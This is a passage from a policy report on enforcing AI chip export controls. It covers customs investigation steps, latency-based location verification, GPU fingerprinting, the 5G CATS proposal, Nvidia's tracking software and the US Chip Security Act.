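2. Ask Nvidia and the server builders what they have sold into the country. A buyer on their lists who filed no report is the first lead.
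3. Put advanced chips on the national control list, so that exports and transit need a permit whatever the use, and make sure officers may open cargo in free trade zones.
4. Score departing and transit shipments, open the riskiest, and offer a reward for tips that lead to a seizure.
5. Ask the power company for every large new connection and compare the addresses with the importers' reports.
6. Inspect the sites where the records disagree most. Officers should choose 59 servers from the list themselves and see them running.
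7. Send the serial numbers of missing machines to the manufacturer and to neighboring customs services.

Nearly all of these steps use powers and tools that customs services already have for other goods. The second step depends most on foreign cooperation, because companies may refuse to share sales data unless the US government encourages them to. If they refuse, customs services can still list buyers from the import reports, but only those who were willing to file them.

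Inspections should come late in the sequence because they use the most staff time. Two officers who visited one site a week would need more than two years to get through Malaysia's 117 projects, and by then many of the chips at the first sites could have moved. If the records identify ten suspicious sites, the same officers can visit them all in ten weeks and then return unannounced to the most suspicious ones.

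The sequence would work best against the large diversions that account for most of the chips known to have been diverted. Power records and satellite images would probably miss a cluster of 100 H100s, which needs only about 130 kilowatts and a few racks. Such a cluster could be enough for someone who only wants to run or modify an existing model, the kind of malicious user Sastry and colleagues worried about in 2024. The best chances of finding it are a search at the border, where the servers may arrive under a false label, and a tip from someone who has seen the machines.

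## Technical tests: can a chip prove where it is?

Inspectors can also check a running chip over the internet. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply must come from nearby. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024), Brass and Aarne proposed using this method to enforce chip export controls. Researchers had already developed it, mainly to check whether cloud companies kept customers' data in the country they had promised.

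GPS is more precise, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data center, and cheap equipment can imitate them. A computer's internet address is also easy to disguise. But nobody can make a reply arrive sooner than the speed of light allows.

### Timing a reply

The check has four steps:

1. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that it has never used before.
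2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key in its hardware and sends the result back.
3. The landmark checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and records the round-trip time.
4. It converts this time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The number has to be new each time, because otherwise someone could record an old reply and send it again.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

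maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 ÷ 2

A round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms) therefore puts the chip within 1,000 km of the landmark. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables take detours and both the routers and the chip need time to process the message. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the bound. If signing took 4 of the 10 ms, for example, the chip is at most 600 km away, but the bound stays at 1,000 km unless the landmark can verify the signing time.

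The check can show that a chip is close to the landmark but never that it is far away, because a late reply may come from Shenzhen or from a congested network in Kuala Lumpur. Brass and Aarne illustrate this with real ping times to a landmark in Osaka. A computer in Tokyo replies in about 9.3 ms, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka, which rules out China. One in Shanghai takes about 48.5 ms, which gives a maximum distance of 4,848 km, although Shanghai is only about 1,360 km from Osaka. A reply that slow doesn't prove that a chip is in China, but it would be a reason to question an owner who registered the chip in Tokyo.

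### Distant borders and close ones

The method works best where the nearest restricted country is far away. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and the shortest possible round-trip times through fiber.

| Landmark | Other place | Distance | Shortest round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Johor Bahru, Malaysia | 25 km | 0.25 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms |
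| Singapore | Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia | 300 km | 3 ms |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | Nanning, China | 330 km | 3.3 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Singapore | Shenzhen, China | 2,600 km | 26 ms |

A landmark in Singapore could accept any reply that takes less than 20 ms and still rule out both Shenzhen and Hainan, China's southern island province. A chip in Singapore would normally reply within a few milliseconds, so the limit leaves plenty of time for slow routers and processing.

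Confirming that a chip is in Hanoi is much harder. The landmark has to reject any reply slower than 3.3 ms to rule out Nanning, and the limit for ruling out all of China is below 1.5 ms because the border is less than 150 km away. A few milliseconds of processing would make a chip that really is in Hanoi fail. This is a practical problem because Vietnam is one of the countries through which C4ADS traced shipments to China. Singapore and Johor Bahru are too close to tell apart, but that matters less if the aim is to rule out China.

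A regulator worried that someone could use a link faster than fiber, such as radio, could instead calculate with the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The regulator could then conclude only that the computer in Tokyo is within 1,400 km of Osaka, an area that includes Shanghai. Brass and Aarne expected this stricter version to raise false alarms often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

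Internet routes add to the problem. In the cited measurements, a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai averaged about 356 ms, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. The remedy is to put landmarks close to the chips, ideally in the same city and with a direct connection to the data center.

That would not be expensive. Brass and Aarne estimated that several dozen landmarks would be enough for the whole world, and that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's estimate is much higher, at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks, plus up to $1 million to develop the chips' firmware (their built-in software). The upper estimate for the landmarks equals about 15 minutes of current revenue for Nvidia's data center business.

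### Tests on networks and on chips

Landmarks can locate a computer more precisely if they are calibrated to the usual signal speed in their region. An undated technical outline, also called *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how to do this. The landmarks first exchange messages with one another to measure how delay relates to distance on real routes. Each landmark then contacts the chip about 20 times and keeps only the fastest reply, because the slower ones mostly reflect temporary congestion. The chip should be where the distance estimates from several landmarks overlap.

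The outline cites a 2022 study that located computers in Europe to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a 2024 study that achieved similar precision in the United States using 450. Neither study tested AI chips. Europe and the United States are also two of the best-connected regions in the world, so precision could be worse in Malaysia or Vietnam.

These regional estimates also assume an ordinary internet connection. An unusually direct private line can make a chip appear closer than it is, whereas the 200 km limit already assumes the fastest possible fiber. A regulator that only needs to rule out China should therefore rely on that limit wherever distances allow, and use the finer estimates to choose which sites to investigate.

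Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also mentions a demonstration on H100s and calls the method one of the most promising solutions. A demonstration shows that the chip can respond, but not how often chips in a busy Malaysian data center would fail the test despite being where their owner says they are, or how well the system would withstand an owner determined to cheat.

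Avellar and Grunewald nevertheless rate the method as highly effective, which seems generous without a large trial. Brass and Aarne expected it to deter companies that fear getting caught, but thought a state or company that didn't mind getting caught could probably get around it. For such an owner, the checks would mainly make cheating more expensive and occasionally expose a mistake.

### Proving which chip replied

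The chip must sign its reply because a distance measurement doesn't show which computer answered. Without the signature, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to answer the challenge while the AI chips ran in Shenzhen. The signature prevents this as long as the secret key never leaves the chip. The replica servers in the Super Micro case would have failed such a test because they contained no working chip.

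An AI chip usually communicates with the internet through the server's ordinary processor, so the AI chip itself has to do the signing. If the ordinary processor had a copy of the key, its owner could separate it from the AI chip, and the timing would not prove where the AI chip is.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) point out that Nvidia did not design its key protection to resist advanced attacks by someone who has the chip in hand. An attacker with specialized laboratory equipment might extract the key, and could then use a copy to sign from anywhere. Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by tiny manufacturing differences, which nobody can copy to another chip.

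The test runs entirely in software. A graphics processor contains many units that work in parallel, and the test program makes them race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The order in which they reach the counter differs slightly from chip to chip. The program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a long list of numbers that serves as the chip's fingerprint.

If a chip always gave the same fingerprint, its owner could save it and send it again. The program therefore starts from a random number called a seed, which determines which parts of the chip are used in each race and how long they wait. A different seed produces a different fingerprint. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds and keep them secret. After the sale, a server would send one unused seed at a time and compare the chip's answer with the recorded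 fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s that they rented through a cloud service. They used two seeds and ran the program ten times per chip and seed, which made 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the manufacturer's records and the other two as later checks. To compare two fingerprints, they added up the differences between corresponding numbers:

difference = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + …

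The closest recorded fingerprint identified the right chip in 98.8 percent of single checks. Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100. In a separate test with 8 chips and 16 seeds, changing the seed clearly changed the fingerprint.

This result is promising, but the experiment was small. ByteDance planned to use about 1,500 times as many chips at its Malaysian site, and near-identical fingerprints become more likely as the number of chips grows. The test also picked the best match among 24 known chips. In an actual inspection, the server would have to check whether a chip's fingerprint was close enough to that of the particular chip it was supposed to be. The 98.8 percent figure doesn't measure how often that check would be wrong.

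Nobody has yet established that a fingerprint stays the same after years of use, a long journey, a restart or a change in temperature. An attacker with a good enough model of the chip might also be able to imitate it. Tee and Happel suggest developing several fingerprinting programs and keeping some in reserve, so that an attacker who defeats one can't count on defeating the next.

Timing is an even more immediate problem. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is very long compared with the time a signal needs to cross a border. If the run time varied by only 1 percent, the landmark would have to allow for:

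2,900 ms × 0.01 × 100 km per ms = 2,900 km

That is more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. An owner who found a way to run the program slightly faster could hide a move of similar distance. A regulator could time a quick signed reply and check the fingerprint separately, but the timed part would again depend on the key. A fingerprint can therefore replace the key in a distance check only if the program becomes much faster or its run time becomes extremely predictable.

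### A 5G radio beside the chip

Variation in reply times from chips at an approved site limits every timing scheme. If most replies take 5 ms but some take 45 ms, the verifier has to accept replies as slow as 45 ms or reject some chips that are at the site. Accepting the slower replies can let a chip in another country pass, because it has an extra 40 ms to respond. *5G CATS*, a November 2026 proposal by engineers at Texas A&M University, is designed to reduce this variation by bypassing the server's ordinary processor and most of the internet.

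In this design, the AI chip's package also holds a 5G mobile radio and a component that handles the keys and can stop the chip from computing. Every approved data center has its own 5G cell, run by a licensed mobile carrier, and the cell's antenna serves as the landmark. The verifier sends a challenge through that cell, and the chip's reply includes the identity of the cell it is using. The verifier compares that identity with the carrier's own records, so a fake antenna with a copied name would not match.

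The engineers simulated the timing, with 20 cells and 1,000 checks per cell, but did not build the radio package. They compared two kinds of 5G service. The default kind, which most public networks use, is designed for high data rates, and the other for short, predictable delays. They specified the comparison with the carrier's records but didn't simulate it.

With the low-delay service, the median round trip was 3.92 ms and the fastest was 3.11 ms. The verifier's time limit was 5.72 ms, which 99.9 percent of honest replies met. The gap between the fastest reply and the limit is about 2.6 ms. Someone who forwarded the signals of a distant chip through the approved cell could therefore hide a connection of about:

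2.6 ms × 100 km per ms = 260 km

The default service had a gap of 39.28 ms, which corresponds to more than 3,900 km. Its main weakness is that a device may have to wait up to 10 ms for its turn to send. A signal delayed by a long detour often still arrives in time for the same turn, so the detour doesn't change the reply time. The low-delay service gives the device a turn every 1.25 ms.

The engineers then added fiber connections of different lengths to the simulation:

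| Extra fiber, one way | Checks rejected, low-delay 5G | Checks rejected, default 5G |
|---|---|---|
| 250 km | 98.8% | 0.1% |
| 500 km | 100% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

A limit that 99.9 percent of honest replies meet still rejects one in a thousand. An earlier design using power lines would have permanently disabled a chip after a failed check. If failures are independent, the chance that an honest chip fails at least once in 1,000 checks is:

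1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

When the engineers applied this rule to their simulated data, it disabled 11 of 20 honest chips. They replaced it with short permissions to compute, which they call leases. A chip that fails a check pauses when its lease runs out and resumes after the next successful check. The verifier also flags any chip that has failed at least nine of its last 1,000 checks. On the same data, this threshold flagged none of the honest chips, all 20 of those with 100 km of extra fiber, and 14 of those with 50 km. Repeated checks can detect a shorter detour than a single check can.

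If real cells performed like this, the design could work even in Hanoi. But each simulated cell served one device, 300 meters from the antenna, with an unobstructed view and no other traffic. A large data center has thousands of chips and a lot of metal. The paper does not claim that a real cell would match its numbers. The result also depends on how the carrier sets up the network. With time slots of 1 ms instead of 0.25 ms, the distance that someone could hide grows from 260 km to 973 km. The design also needs a new chip package and a private cell at every approved site, so it could not work for chips already in use.

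### Nvidia's software and the fear of backdoors

ActuIA's *Foster Bill* reports that Nvidia once said it could not track its products after a sale. In December 2025, news outlets reported that it had built software to do roughly that. According to TechInformed, customers install the software themselves, and it estimates which country a chip is in from the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. Evertiq (2025) reports that it would work first on Blackwell chips, while Nvidia studied whether it could support the older Hopper and Ampere generations, which include the H100 and A100.

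In its announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software as a way to monitor power use, temperature and faults. It stressed that the service was optional and could only read data, and that its chips have no tracking hardware, kill switches (which let someone disable a system remotely) or backdoors (hidden ways into a system). According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but the company would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

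Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that the product, Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. It is free and supports Hopper and newer chips. But Nvidia offers attestation, the cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered, only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. The H100 and H200, which appear in many of the alleged smuggling cases, are Hopper chips, so for them the service reports what the installed software finds, without that proof.

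*5G CATS* points out that an operator can also remove the software. In November 2026, Nvidia decided to require the software at neoclouds outside the United States. This makes removal less of a weakness, because Nvidia can refuse to sell more chips to a company that stops reporting, but it has no such power over someone who bought smuggled chips from a reseller.

The main objections to mandatory tracking concern feasibility and trust. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,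 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the bill, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia's own product makes it hard to argue that estimating a chip's country is infeasible. It is more reasonable to question whether the estimate would hold up against a skilled cheater.

Nvidia's argument about trust is stronger. In 2025 the company warned that a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. This warning applies much more to designs that can stop a chip, such as 5G CATS, than to software that only answers a timing message. Software experts think Nvidia could verify location without weakening its chips' security, according to Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

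China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 to explain whether its chips contained backdoors, which Reuters traces to American calls for location verification. Nvidia strongly denied that they did. Location checks shouldn't cause problems for a chip sold to China under a US license, since it would correctly report that it was in China. But if the Chinese government expects US rules to change again, it has reason to worry about any chip that regularly contacts an American server. Nvidia has published the software's code, which lets customers check what the software sends but not whether the hardware contains a backdoor.

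### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on location verification is the Chip Security Act. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025. Eight House members from both parties followed on May 15. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says the bill would require chipmakers to include location technology in a chip before exporting it. According to Reuters, Foster had planned to go further and wanted regulators to write rules that would also stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

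The current text of the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, is milder than the bill's reputation. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes this version, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, reexported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism may be a timing check or a periodic audit at the buyer's site, so Commerce could comply with the law without making any chip report its location.

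Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the word "periodic" doesn't require surprise inspections and that an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled one. This is a reasonable concern after the Super Micro case. Commerce could address it in the regulations, since the bill doesn't forbid random visits.

Support for the bill also reflects commercial interests. Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China* quotes an NBC News report on six companies that endorsed the bill in a letter. The companies specialize in tracking sensitive shipments, so they could gain customers from a mandate, while chipmakers could lose some.

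The bill's best chance of passing is as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Its House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, drafted an amendment to attach it to an earlier defense bill. In November 2026, senators were considering it and two other chip security bills for this year's version. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled support on December 3 for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the package. As of December 5, no US law required location verification. If the defense bill includes the committee's text and becomes law this month, the requirement may not take effect until late 2027.

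### Chips that send no reply

A small country looking for hidden chips can expect limited help from any of these systems at first. Chips sold before a mandate are the largest gap. Brass and Aarne thought a firmware update could probably add the timing check to existing chips such as the H100, but someone has to install it, and the owners of smuggled chips have no reason to. Fingerprints have to be on record before anyone can compare them, though an inspector could record them during a visit.

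New hardware takes even longer. Ansari cites an estimate that the more ambitious mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and another 4 years to be present in enough of the chips in use. Ansari also argues that such hardware should be judged by whether tampering leaves evidence, since no design will stop every attacker.

Chips in storage or on a truck can't respond because they have no power. Avellar and Grunewald note that the timing method therefore misses diversion between export and installation, which is when most of the alleged smugglers acted. The method also couldn't distinguish the H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong from chips that someone was hiding, since neither would respond.

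An offline data center can also run chips without responding to any landmark. Training a model requires fast connections inside the building but none to the outside, and the engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur brought their data on hard drives. A chip with expiring leases would stop working at such a site. That would stop smugglers from using it there, but it would also make the chip unusable for honest customers who keep their systems offline for security.

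Huawei and other makers outside US jurisdiction have no obligation to take part, so their chips would not appear in the system. Knowing a chip's location also doesn't identify its user. A B200 in Johor can train a model for a company in Beijing while staying at its licensed location.

Some small countries are far enough from China to make the test easier. The Maldives, one of the transit countries that Rybicki named, is about 3,000 km away, so a landmark there could allow a delay of almost 30 ms. But *Location Verification for AI Chips* warns that in places with less developed networks, even domestic traffic may travel through another country. A chip that really is in the Maldives could then appear much farther from the landmark than it is, so the landmark would have to connect directly to the local data centers.

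Missing replies are useful only if the authorities know which chips should be replying. Suppose a country has registered 10,000 chips and smugglers have taken 100 of them abroad, where they no longer reply. If repairs or network faults keep 2 percent of the remaining 9,900 offline on an ordinary day, another 198 chips will fail to reply, so smuggled chips will account for only about a third of the missing replies. If only 0.2 percent of the remaining chips stay offline for a whole month, a list of chips that have not replied for that long would contain the 100 smuggled ones and about 20 others. Inspectors could visit the sites where those 120 chips should be. Chips that entered the country without registration would not be on the list.
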